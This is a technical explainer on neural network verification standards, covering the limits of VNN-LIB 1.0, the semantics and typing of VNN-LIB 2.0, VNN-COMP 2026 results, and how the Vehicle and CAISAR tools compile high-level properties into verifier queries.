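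Long VNN-LIB files take time to parse. TorchVNNLIB's developer measured about 152 milliseconds to parse a typical file, against 1.4 milliseconds to load the binary version. A thousand such files would take about two and a half minutes, which is a nuisance for repeated runs but little compared with a timeout of 100 seconds for each query. But some verifiers' parsers were much slower than they needed to be. Daggitt (2025) reports in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that the new version's shared parsers ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of some existing tools.

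The missing link to the data causes more trouble for reuse. A robustness query contains the limits for each pixel, calculated by rescaling an image and adding and subtracting ε. It has no field for the image's place in the dataset, the scaling or ε. Users have to generate every file again to try a larger ε, and reconstruct the calculation from the limits if they suspect a scaling mistake. In DNNV's language, by contrast, the property file could load the image and divide ε by the right constant.

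A property about a whole dataset needs a separate region around each image. Cordeiro and colleagues note that training sets contain from thousands to hundreds of millions of items, too many to write out individually. VNN-COMP's instance generators partly compensate, because they can keep the choice of images and the scaling in code. This makes the generators more useful to reuse than the instances they produce, but they follow no shared format.

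### Moving the property into the network

Some properties did not fit VNN-LIB 1.0 at all. Benchmark authors then changed the network until the remaining query was simple enough.

The ml4acopf benchmark comes from power engineering. Its networks take the electricity demand at different points of a grid and predict a solution to the "AC optimal power flow" problem, which is how to run the generators within the grid's physical limits. The benchmark is meant to bound how badly a prediction can break those limits, for example by leaving power unbalanced at a node or overloading a line. Checking this takes sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the benchmark adds a second part to each network. The first part makes the prediction using only matrix multiplication and ReLU. The second computes the size of each violation from that prediction, using trigonometric, quadratic and sigmoid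 functions. The query then only has to compare that size with a tolerance.

This moved the difficulty from the query language to the verifier, which now had to handle sines and cosines as network operators. It may also have encouraged better tools. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team extended branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions and named ml4acopf as an example of what this made possible. (Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions either, so this workaround is still necessary.)

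LinearizeNN concerns a controller that keeps an aircraft on course along a taxiway. Its authors had approximated the controller with simple linear formulas and wanted to prove that its output Y always stays close to them:

A·X + b + lower margin ≤ Y ≤ A·X + b + upper margin

The permitted range for Y depends on the input X. To express this, the authors added a skip connection, which carries X past the network's layers to its output, and a linear layer that combines X with Y.

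For the small example network, suppose the property is "y is at most x1 + x2", which is true for inputs between 0 and 1. A skip connection carries x1 and x2 to the end of the network, where a new last layer computes z = y − x1 − x2. The query becomes "z is greater than 0", with the inputs constrained only by their ranges, and it is unsat because the property holds.

It is not clear that VNN-LIB 1.0 made this necessary. The condition is linear, and linear real arithmetic allows a comparison between Y_0 and a sum of inputs. But LinearizeNN gives "the VNN-LIB limitation" as the reason, and Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 could not express. The competition's rules describe specifications with separate conditions on inputs and outputs, which leaves no place for a comparison that mixes the two. The limit seems to have come from what the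 tools accepted rather than from SMT-LIB, but version 1.0 had no grammar against which to check this.

Both workarounds also went beyond the network format that Demarchi and colleagues described. Their list of 21 supported ONNX operators did not include sine or cosine, and they limited the standard for the time being to networks whose layers form a simple sequence, which excludes skip connections.

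Part of the NN4Sys benchmark concerns learned indexes, which are neural networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the top network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not readily handle this switch, so NN4Sys instead uses one larger network trained to do the whole job.

### What a proof about the changed network covers

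*VNN-LIB 2.0* objects that such changes make the verified ONNX file differ from the files people deploy and run. How much this matters depends on the change.

In ml4acopf and LinearizeNN, the larger network still contains the original one. A proof about the larger network carries over to the original if the added layers compute what they were meant to. But those layers are now part of the property, and someone who reads only the query cannot check them. If ml4acopf's second part had a wrong sign in its formula for power balance, the query would look the same and the verifier would produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The added layers also make the networks harder to reuse, because anyone who wants to test a different property must first remove them.

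The NN4Sys replacement and the original tree have different weights and may give different answers for the same database key, so a proof about the replacement does not show that a database using the original is safe. The benchmark can still measure how well verifiers handle networks of this kind, which is the competition's purpose.

Comparing two runs of the same network also requires changing the network file, because version 1.0 allows only one network with one input. NN4Sys includes properties that need this comparison, such as the requirement that a larger input produce a larger output. Users usually merged two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The merged file keeps the original weights but does not indicate that the copies are identical. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0*, this prevents the verifier from reusing bounds from one copy for the other. Version 2.0 lets users declare the two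 copies separately and mark them as equal.

### What the minimal format achieved

Ladner and colleagues defend VNN-LIB 1.0 as simple enough for each tool to parse easily. A team could write a basic reader without supporting the rest of SMT-LIB, which mattered for small research groups. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* credits the standard formats, together with automatic installation, with making verifiers more accessible. In 2021, DNNV's developers had to translate one problem for thirteen verifiers. All thirteen entries in the 2026 competition took ONNX and VNN-LIB files.

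Wide adoption alone does not show that the format was well designed, because the competition required it. But version 1.0 remained useful after version 2.0 appeared. In 2026, 26 of the 30 benchmarks still included version 1.0 files, and developers used them when their tools encountered unfamiliar constructs in version 2.0.

A more ambitious language in 2021 might have put teams off, and its designers would have had to guess which properties people wanted to write. The workarounds in ml4acopf, LinearizeNN and NN4Sys later showed some of those properties. Leaving out the grammar is harder to defend, because the format was easy to read due to how little it could express, and a written grammar would not have made it harder to read. The grammar of version 2.0 covers several networks, hidden layers and number types, and still fits on one page.

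## How VNN-LIB 2.0 defines what a query means

A grammar settles which files are valid, but it does not settle what question a valid file asks. SMT-LIB, the solver language behind VNN-LIB 1.0, has an advantage here because its queries contain everything the solver needs. The small example network, which computes the distance between x1 and x2, takes five lines of SMT-LIB:

```
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))
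(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (= y (+ (relu (- x1 x2)) (relu (- x2 x1)))))
```

"ite" stands for if-then-else, so the first line defines ReLU. The last line defines y. The user completes the query by adding limits on the inputs and a condition on y. The SMT-LIB standard defines the meaning of every symbol in the query.

Writing a large network this way is impractical. *CAMUS* (2019), an early proposal for specifying vision systems, points out that SMT-LIB has no built-in type for tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that networks compute with, so users have to encode them by other means. *VNN-LIB 2.0* argues that keeping the network in a separate file also lets the verifier work on the file that people deploy, rather than on a re-encoded copy that nobody can run. But the meaning of the query then depends on the ONNX file, whose operators have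 no formal definition.

ONNX also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 operator sets by 2023, with 149 operator additions and 217 updates. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that each node in an ONNX file refers to a specific version of an operator, so the same operator name can stand for different functions in two files. *TorchLean* (2026) adds that most verifiers use their own definitions of the operators, separate from those in the software that trained the network. If the two definitions of an operator differ, the verifier's proof applies to a slightly different network than the one that was trained.

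### The network theory

The designers of VNN-LIB 2.0 could have picked one ONNX version and defined its operators themselves, but they would have needed a new VNN-LIB for every ONNX release. Instead, they listed what the query language needs to know about a network format and left the details open. They call this list a network theory. It has to supply:

- the element types, such as 32-bit floating-point numbers or 32-bit integers, and the set of numbers that each type covers;
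- the format of a tensor and the array of numbers it represents;
- the format of a model (for ONNX, the contents of an .onnx file), with the types and shapes of its inputs and outputs;
- a way to refer to the output of any node inside the model;
- the function that the model computes for each of those node outputs;
- the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic on these numbers;
- a test for whether two models are isomorphic, which roughly means that they have the same graph but may have different weights.

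The rest of the language builds on this list. For example, to decide whether "Y is greater than 1" is true for some input, one applies the theory's function for Y to that input and compares the result with 1 using the theory's "greater than".

In practice, each ONNX operator set corresponds to one network theory. If ONNX gains a new floating-point type, only the theory has to change. The query file does not name the operator set, because the verifier is supposed to read it from the ONNX file. Repeating a result therefore requires knowing both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* notes that people sometimes fail to record these versions. A network theory could also describe other formats, such as PyTorch's own model files.

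This solution defines what a query means only once someone has defined what the network computes, and for ONNX that definition is still missing. If two verifiers give opposite answers because they treat an operator differently, VNN-LIB 2.0 can establish that they received the same query, but not which one models the network correctly.

### The example query in version 2.0

A version 2.0 file starts with a line giving the version. The rest of the query for "y is at most 1" looks like this:

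```
(declare-network dist
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The declaration gives each input and output a name, a number type and a shape. Here X is a list of two numbers and Y a list of one. If X were instead an array with rows and columns, X[0,1] would always be the value in row 0, column 1. This removes the confusion in version 1.0 over how to number such values in a single list.

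The user tells the verifier which ONNX file belongs to "dist". The names X and Y do not have to match any names in that file, so a query still works if exporting the network again changes those names. This matters for benchmarks that people reuse for years.

Typing rules then catch several kinds of mistake before verification starts. A variable needs exactly one index per dimension, and each index must fit the declared shape, so a reference to Y[1] in this query is an error. Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and any constant must belong to that type, so 0.5 is presumably valid next to a floating-point variable but not next to an integer. Constants take their type from the variables around them, so a comparison without variables, such as 0 ≤ 1, is invalid even though it is true. The network must also match the query's declarations. If the ONNX file has three inputs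 but the query declares two, the query has no defined meaning.

For a valid query and a matching set of models, the definition of its meaning is short:

the query is satisfiable if there are input tensors for which every assertion is true, when each output has the value that its model computes from those inputs.

With X = (0.8, 0.3), the example network gives Y[0] = 0.5. This input meets the four limits on X but violates the last assertion, so it does not satisfy the query. No other input satisfies it either, so the query is unsat.

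This also resolves the disagreement over whether a file lists safe or unsafe outputs. Under version 2.0, if a cruise-control file lists the safe accelerations, "sat" means that a safe acceleration is possible. Users still have to negate their property themselves, and the file does not record the original property.

The designers also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language whose type checker can check mathematical proofs. This forces the syntax, typing rules and meaning of queries to be consistent with one another. The Agda version provides the definitions needed to prove a verifier correct, though it doesn't include such a proof. For example, someone could use these definitions to prove that a program for simplifying queries never changes the answer.

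The printed text of *VNN-LIB 2.0* is not fully reliable. Its grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names, but one of its sample queries calls a network "f-copy". Developers can try such a file on the official parser, which version 1.0 did not have.

### Permission to ignore rounding

The example declares its variables as "real". Networks normally run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, but many verifiers calculate as if the network used exact real numbers. Version 1.0 files could also declare variables as Real, but that version had no rule on whether verifiers could ignore rounding.

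Real and floating-point arithmetic can give different answers to the same query. For example, a network that adds 1 to its input and then subtracts 1 returns its input unchanged in real arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 0 for an input of 0.00000001, because 1.00000001 rounds to 1. The query "is there an input of at least 0.00000001 with an output of 0 or less?" is therefore unsat for real numbers and sat for the network as it runs.

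VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the person who writes the query responsible for deciding whether a verifier may ignore rounding, because ruling that such verifiers do not comply with the standard would have excluded many existing tools. By using "real" for all variables, the writer explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. Using "float32" does not give the verifier this permission.

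The network theory makes real-valued queries easy to define. They use a second theory, built from the first. It uses the same model files, has "real" as its only number type, checks the shapes of inputs and outputs but not their types, and replaces the function the network computes with its real-number version. The grammar and the definition of satisfiability stay the same.

A verifier can still ignore rounding on a "float32" query, but if it then returns a wrong "unsat", the type makes clear that the verifier is at fault. Developers can also move gradually towards exact floating-point verification, since both kinds of query can exist side by side.

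### Several inputs, hidden values and several networks

Version 2.0 also allows a query to involve more than one network, and a network to have more than one input or output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* gives the example of a network that takes an image and ten numbers describing it, and returns a box around an object and a score for each of 1,000 classes.

The verifier matches declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by their order. If a new export swaps the image and the ten numbers, the typing rules catch the mistake because the shapes no longer fit. They can't detect a swap between two inputs with the same type and shape.

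A query can also refer to values inside the network. In the example network, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive, so the two ReLUs should never both be active. If the ONNX file calls their joint output "relu_out", the declaration of the network needs one more line, placed between the input and the output:

```
(declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")
```

The assertions "H[0] is greater than 0" and "H[1] is greater than 0" then require an input that activates both ReLUs, and the query is unsat. Unlike the declarations of X and Y, the declaration of H depends on a name inside the ONNX file, so exporting the network again can break it.

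Comparisons between inputs and outputs no longer require an added skip connection, as they did in the LinearizeNN benchmark. In version 2.0, the opposite of "y is at most x1 + x2" is simply:

```
(assert (> Y[0] (+ X[0] X[1])))
```

A query with several networks can describe a teacher network and the smaller student network trained to imitate it, or an encoder and the decoder that reads its output. Two optional statements describe how the networks are related. "equal-to" means that two declarations use the same model file, so two different files don't qualify even if they compute the same function. "isomorphic-to" means that the graphs match but the weights may differ, as they do after retraining or quantisation (storing a network's numbers at lower precision).

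### Does y ever fall as x1 rises?

Some properties, such as monotonicity, compare two runs of one network. For a network that estimates the risk of a loan, monotonicity could mean that a larger debt never lowers the estimate. In the example network, the question is whether y can fall when x1 rises and x2 stays the same.

A single run cannot answer this, so with VNN-LIB 1.0 the user first has to merge two copies into one ONNX file. The merged network has three inputs: X_0 and X_1 are the lower and higher values of x1, and X_2 is the shared value of x2. It works as follows:

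1. The first matrix multiplication computes X_0 − X_2, X_2 − X_0, X_1 − X_2 and X_2 − X_1.
2. ReLU turns negative results into 0.
3. The second matrix multiplication adds the first two results to give Y_0 and the last two to give Y_1.

After limiting the inputs to values between 0 and 1, the query needs two more lines:

```
(assert (<= X_0 X_1))
(assert (> Y_0 Y_1))
```

In version 2.0, the original ONNX file stays as it is and the query declares it twice:

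```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The file also needs the limits on A and C, which are the same as before. Both queries are sat because, with x2 = 1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 brings it closer to x2, so y falls from 1 to 0. In the version 2.0 query, this counterexample is A = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), which gives B[0] = 1 and D[0] = 0.

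This counterexample is easy to find whether or not the verifier knows that the copies are the same, but knowing this helps more with a proof. Most simply, both copies have the same input limits, so the verifier can compute bounds for one and reuse them for the other. It can also reason about how the copies differ. Suppose the query fixes x2 at 0, where y equals x1 and the property holds. If a verifier computes separate ranges for the two copies, it finds that B[0] and D[0] each lie between 0 and 1, which does not rule out a fall. But because the weights are identical, it can compare the copies one ReLU at a time. The input to the first ReLU is x1, which is at least as high in the second copy, so its output cannot fall. The input to the second ReLU is −x1, which is never positive, so its output is 0 in both copies. Therefore y cannot fall, and the verifier can prove the query unsat without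 any splitting.

A verifier could in principle detect the repetition in a merged file, but "equal-to" makes that search unnecessary. *VNN-LIB 2.0* states that such sharing should improve efficiency "drastically" but reports no measurements.

### How many tools use it

Daggitt announced the finished standard on 14 December 2025, about seven months before teams submitted their tools to VNN-COMP 2026. He described the upgrade as three steps: add the official library, change the code that reads the property, and support a new command line. He also planned for students to offer help to existing verifier teams.

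The competition adopted the new format quickly. Ladner and colleagues list all 24 regular-track benchmarks as available in version 2.0, and they list parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. But these benchmarks also came in version 1.0, the only version SobolBox accepts, and the competition report does not record how often tools used the version 1.0 files instead. The regular track therefore offers little evidence of how well the tools handled version 2.0.

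A tool that reads version 2.0 may still use little of it. *VNN-LIB Python*, the official Python package, can convert a query to the form that earlier competitions used, so a team can upgrade without changing the rest of its verifier. However, that older form was not designed for queries about several networks.

Four benchmarks in the extended track are a better test because they came only in version 2.0. Each has 50 queries. The table shows how many each tool solved:

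| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | 19 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu, isomorphic networks | 50 | 38 | 40 | 32 | – | – |
| ACAS Xu, monotonicity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | – |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

A dash can mean that a tool did not enter or that it timed out on every query, because Ladner and colleagues omit tools in both cases. The other seven of the 13 tools appear in none of the four results, although some of them, such as NeuralSAT, entered only the regular track.

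At least six verifiers could handle some queries that had no version 1.0 file within months of the standard's release, which is fast for research software. It is less clear from the results whether the new statements make proofs easier. All 50 monotonicity queries and all 50 multimodal queries were sat, so a good search for counterexamples was enough. The isomorphic benchmark is more informative, since α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its queries unsat, compared with 40 for PyRAT, 34 for vibecheck and 28 for CORA. PyRAT's team attributes the tool's ability to handle relations between inputs and networks to its bounding method, which tracks how values depend on one another. The competition did not run the same queries with and without "isomorphic-to", so the statement's own contribution can't be determined from these results.

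On the 50 cruise-control queries, α,β-CROWN answered unsat 34 times, while vibecheck and PyRAT each answered sat 17 times. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query must have received both answers, yet none of the three tools lost points for it. The query probably has a counterexample so close to the limit that rounding decides whether it counts.

The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 in the next competition, which would also let benchmark authors remove some of their workarounds. As long as a benchmark comes in both versions with the same networks, version 1.0 must be able to describe those networks, and LinearizeNN still had its skip connection in 2026.

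### What users still cannot write

VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers, the logical terms "for every" and "there is". A query can only test whether some input meets its constraints, which is enough to prove or refute a statement about every input, but not a property that mixes the two quantifiers. For example, "for every x2, there is an x1 that makes y equal to 0" is true of the example network, since one can choose x1 equal to x2. A counterexample would be an x2 for which every x1 makes y nonzero, and a query cannot express a condition on every x1.

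The language also does not convert between number types. Adding a 16-bit floating-point number to a 32-bit one would be safe if the result had 32 bits, but the typing rules forbid it. This restricts one of the intended uses of "isomorphic-to". A user can declare a 32-bit network and its 16-bit version as isomorphic, but the query cannot compare their outputs if they have different types. Declaring everything as "real" solves the typing problem, but it also allows the verifier to ignore rounding during the calculation, which is one of the ways the two networks differ.

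All networks in a query must use the same ONNX operator set; otherwise, the verifier should report an error. Comparing last year's network with a retrained one may therefore require exporting the old network again, which changes the file under test. The designers are discussing how to accept different but compatible operator sets.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, one line declares a whole image, which makes a robustness query about a third shorter than in version 1.0, but every pixel still needs its own lower and upper limit. Queries still have no link to a dataset. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a higher-level specification language should connect variables to existing datasets.

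Verifiers don't have to support every feature. Like SMT-LIB, the standard defines named subsets of the language, and a verifier can report through the new command line that it accepts, for example, only queries about a single network. This makes the standard easier for small teams to adopt, but some valid queries will not run on every compliant tool. Unlike in version 1.0, another program can check in advance whether a verifier supports a query.

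### The effort to define ONNX operators

The ONNX Safety-Related Profile group (SONNX) may provide the definition that VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves open. It formed within the ONNX community in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX precisely enough for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations CEA and ONERA. In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues called the group "still embryonic".

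Jenn's talk at the DATE 2026 conference, *W03.3 SONNX*, presented the aims, methods and initial results of SONNX. *Dependable AI*, a news item from Critical Software, one of the member companies, describes two papers accepted in 2026. The first defines operators at a mathematical level and an implementation level, and proves that the implementation follows the mathematics. The second does the same for whole ONNX graphs. Its mathematical level allows the operators to run in any of several possible orders. The paper then fixes one implementation and proves that its results are correct and always the same.

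This is close to what a network theory needs, which is a function for each model. Verifier developers could also run the group's reference code next to their own and look for differences. But the work is far from covering ONNX. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies the first paper, handles only selected operators, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* reports that the group had announced no release date for its profile as of 2026. After the release, someone would still have to turn the profile into a network theory.

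*TorchLean* instead converts the ONNX file and the query into a compact format for the proof checker Lean, where each part of the network has an exact definition. This avoids waiting for ONNX, but the conversion is done by a short Python program that Lean does not check. If the program converts an operator incorrectly, Lean will correctly check a proof about the wrong network.

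## How Vehicle and CAISAR let a property be written once for several tools

VNN-LIB 2.0 defines what a query means, but engineers still have to work out which query to write. They state requirements in metres or doses, for every image in a dataset, or for a whole system that contains a network, while verifiers accept only constraints on the network's raw numerical inputs and outputs. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2025), people usually write the same property once for the training software, once for the verifier and once for the proof about the surrounding system. They then have to judge informally whether the three versions match.

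In a 2018 survey of neural-network safety, Huang and colleagues asked for a higher-level specification language. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both Vehicle and CAISAR, describe these two tools as the major attempts to build one.

### The embedding gap

Vehicle's developers illustrate the problem using the example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre of the road. A neural network takes the latest two readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property they want to prove is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

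No verifier can take this property directly, because it concerns the wind, the car's motion and any number of time steps. But it leads to a simpler requirement on the network. Call the latest reading a, the previous one b and the network's output c. In each time step the car moves by its velocity plus the wind speed, which gives

next position = 2a − b + c + (wind shift) − 2 × (error in a) + (error in b)

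The last three terms add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 metres. The car therefore stays within 3 metres of the centre if 2a − b + c always lies between −1.25 and 1.25. The network's output has to satisfy this condition for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, the full range possible while the car is on the road.

However, the network does not read metres. Networks learn better from inputs on a common scale, so the program around this one adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 into 0 to 1. Daggitt and colleagues call this encoding function e, and they call the function that decodes the network's output u. (For the car, u leaves the output unchanged.) If f is the network, the controller that the rest of the system uses is u(f(e(x))). The full proof has three parts:

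1. The network f meets some condition on its raw inputs and outputs.
2. For any network that meets this condition, the controller u(f(e(x))) meets the requirement in metres.
3. Any controller that meets the requirement in metres keeps the car on the road.

A verifier can prove the first part, and the third suits an interactive theorem prover, a program in which people write proofs and the computer checks them. Neither suits the second part, because verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary encoding functions, and in a theorem prover the user would have to write out the raw condition by hand, which can involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link the two proofs.

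Some inputs are awkward to encode even in principle. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input stored as 0 or 1. A query can require the value to be 0 or 1, but every such "or" can greatly increase the verifier's work. People therefore usually allow any value from 0 to 1, and the verifier may return a counterexample with a value such as 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

### The car's property in Vehicle

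With some names changed, the specification that Daggitt and colleagues give for the car looks like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
latest = 0
previous = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

rescale : Readings -> Readings
rescale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

staysClose : Readings -> Bool
staysClose r =
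  let c = controller (rescale r) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < c + 2 * (r ! latest) - (r ! previous) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => staysClose r
```

The exclamation mark looks up a value in an array, so "r ! latest" is the latest reading. The last line means "for all readings r, if r is in range, the output stays close". Users don't have to negate the property themselves, whereas VNN-LIB requires them to. The limits are in metres, and the rescaling is part of the specification, so an engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can check both.

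Vehicle's types include array sizes, as in VNN-LIB 2.0. For example, "Tensor Real [2]" is an array of exactly two numbers, so Vehicle rejects a reference to a third number before it calls a verifier. DNNV's property language, DNNP, has no such check.

The specification gives only the network's type. The user supplies the ONNX file when running Vehicle, and can supply datasets and parameters in the same way. A robustness specification for an image classifier can therefore declare a set of images, their labels and the distance ε, and state the property once for all the images. To try a larger ε, the user changes one parameter and runs Vehicle again.

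### From one property to two queries

Vehicle's compiler turns the specification into queries in five steps.

1. Normalisation replaces each function name with its definition. This leaves one formula about a and b, in which the network's inputs are (a + 4)/8 and (b + 4)/8.
2. Verifiers search for inputs that exist, so the compiler negates "for all". The property fails if there are readings in range for which 2a − b + c is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.
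3. The compiler removes conditionals. The car's property has none, but "if p then q else r" would become "p and q, or else not p and r".
4. It splits the formula at each remaining "or". Here this gives two queries, one for each limit.
5. It introduces the network's raw inputs, X[0] = (a + 4)/8 and X[1] = (b + 4)/8, solves these equations to get a = 8·X[0] − 4 and b = 8·X[1] − 4, and substitutes the results for a and b.

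In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query for the lower limit is:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The query for the upper limit has the same input ranges, and its last line requires the sum to be at least 5.25. The car's property holds if both queries are unsat. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to the original units. For example, it converts X = (0.75, 0.25) to readings of 2 and −2 metres.

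It is hard to tell from these numbers alone that they concern a road, but the example is small enough to check by hand. The lower reading limit becomes (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375, and 2a − b becomes 16·X[0] − 8·X[1] − 4, which is why −1.25 turns into 2.75.

The fifth step is the one that bridges the embedding gap, and the first version of Vehicle could barely do it. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues used a car controller that read metres directly. If a specification passed v + 2 to a network instead of v, the compiler stopped with an error. (The other steps already worked, and the verifier Marabou proved both queries for a controller with more than 20,000 nodes in about 20 seconds on a laptop.)

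Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) explain why the step is difficult in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. In SMT-LIB, a compiler could declare a and b as extra variables and add the equations that link them to the network's inputs. VNN-LIB only has variables for the network's own values, so the compiler has to solve the equations first. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes time proportional to n³ in the worst case, and even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.

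The compiler avoids most of this work by solving for a whole array at once where it can. It also merges repeated uses of a network on the same input, since "f(a) is above 0 and f(a) is below 1" needs only one copy of f. With these measures, it turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity, its running time grew in proportion to the number of inputs over the tested range of 100 to 6,000. When forced to work number by number, the compiler quickly became impractical on robustness properties, even for fairly small networks. These times cover only the translation, not the time a verifier needs for the 42 queries.

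Vehicle doesn't extend what verifiers can prove. It rejects properties that mix "for every" with "there is" and encodings that its equation solver cannot invert. Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the compiler reports which part caused the problem.

### Training on the same specification

Networks often don't learn a property from examples alone, so a network is likely to fail verification unless it was trained to satisfy the property. Vehicle can also compile the specification into a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces. DL2, one of Vehicle's five translations, measures roughly how far each constraint is from holding. If 2a − b + c is 2 for some pair of readings, it exceeds the limit of 1.25 by 0.75, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that excess.

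Using one specification for both training and verification prevents the training objective from differing from the verified property. Cordeiro and colleagues point to published work in which this mistake occurred even for simple robustness.

Training on a property does not replace verification. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) describes such methods as assuming that a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification, and that a network that satisfies it has a low loss. But training only tries a sample of inputs, and a network can do well on all of them and still fail on others. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their loss functions cannot guarantee the property and call this an open problem.

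### Passing the result to a theorem prover

Once a verifier has answered the queries, Vehicle can export the property to a theorem prover. In Agda, the car's controller appears as a function whose inner workings are unknown, together with the statement that it meets the requirement in metres. The proof about the car uses this statement without representing the network's weights. This matters because, as of 2025, the largest network verified purely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons.

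Agda users may recheck their files several times a minute, so running the Marabou verifier each time would make Agda unusable. Vehicle stores Marabou's results in a file with a hash of the network, a fingerprint that changes if the network file does. On each recheck, Agda calls Vehicle to compare the stored hash with that of the current network file. If someone has retrained the network, the proof fails until Vehicle verifies the new version.

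The 2022 version of Vehicle could not detect edits to the exported statement in the Agda file, whether accidental or deliberate.

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added export to three more provers: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved the car safe in all four provers. The export code took between 720 and 981 lines per prover, compared with about 64,000 lines for Vehicle's training and verification parts, which all four share. This is good evidence that the design allows reuse with little extra work, although three of the provers also needed new libraries for arrays. The hash check works only in Agda and Rocq. In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the user has to make sure the network is still the one Vehicle verified.

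The same team then used every part of Vehicle on a harder problem. A network with five inputs, including a patient's current drug concentration, age and weight, recommends doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. To get a requirement on the network, the team assumed that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. Every earlier dose is then already wearing off, so it is enough that

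current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit

The peak depends on exponentials that Marabou cannot compute exactly. The specification uses rounded bounds instead, and the Rocq proof shows these bounds are correct. The team trained a small network on the specification, verified it with Marabou, and completed the proof in about 1,200 lines of Rocq. As far as they know, nobody had previously proved this kind of unlimited-time guarantee for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover.

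The proof rules out overdoses but does not show that the treatment works, since a network that always recommended a dose of zero would also satisfy the property. The body is modelled as a single compartment of blood, and the training data came from a simulation. The Rocq proof covers a range of absorption and elimination rates, but Marabou verifies the network for one chosen set of rates at a time.

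### How CAISAR moves the calculation into the network

CAISAR comes from CEA List, a French public research institute. It builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs, and uses Why3's language, WhyML. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) extend WhyML with models, vectors and datasets.

A CAISAR specification can load several ONNX files and a table of data. The expression `nn2 @@ (nn1 @@ input)` applies one network to an input and a second network to the result. One of the paper's examples requires two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other for all inputs between 0 and 1, a property someone might want to prove after compressing a network.

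CAISAR also has to turn such properties into queries that existing verifiers accept, but unlike Vehicle, it extends the network with the calculations that a simple query cannot express. For the car, CAISAR would put a layer that computes (a + 4)/8 and (b + 4)/8 before the controller, and another that computes 2a − b + c after it. The verifier would receive a larger ONNX file that takes inputs in metres, and the query would only have to limit those inputs to ±3.25 and the output to ±1.25. If a property involves several networks, CAISAR merges them into one file.

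Benchmark authors had applied the same workaround by hand for VNN-LIB 1.0, as in ml4acopf and LinearizeNN. CAISAR builds the extra layers from a written specification, so a reader can see what they are meant to compute. The verified file still differs from the deployed one.

The two methods suit different verifiers. Vehicle does not change the network, but its queries for the car compare inputs with outputs in a single constraint. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues found that verifiers based on bound propagation could not handle such constraints, so they connected Vehicle to Marabou first. CAISAR's queries avoid these constraints, but the verifier must support every operator that CAISAR adds to the network.

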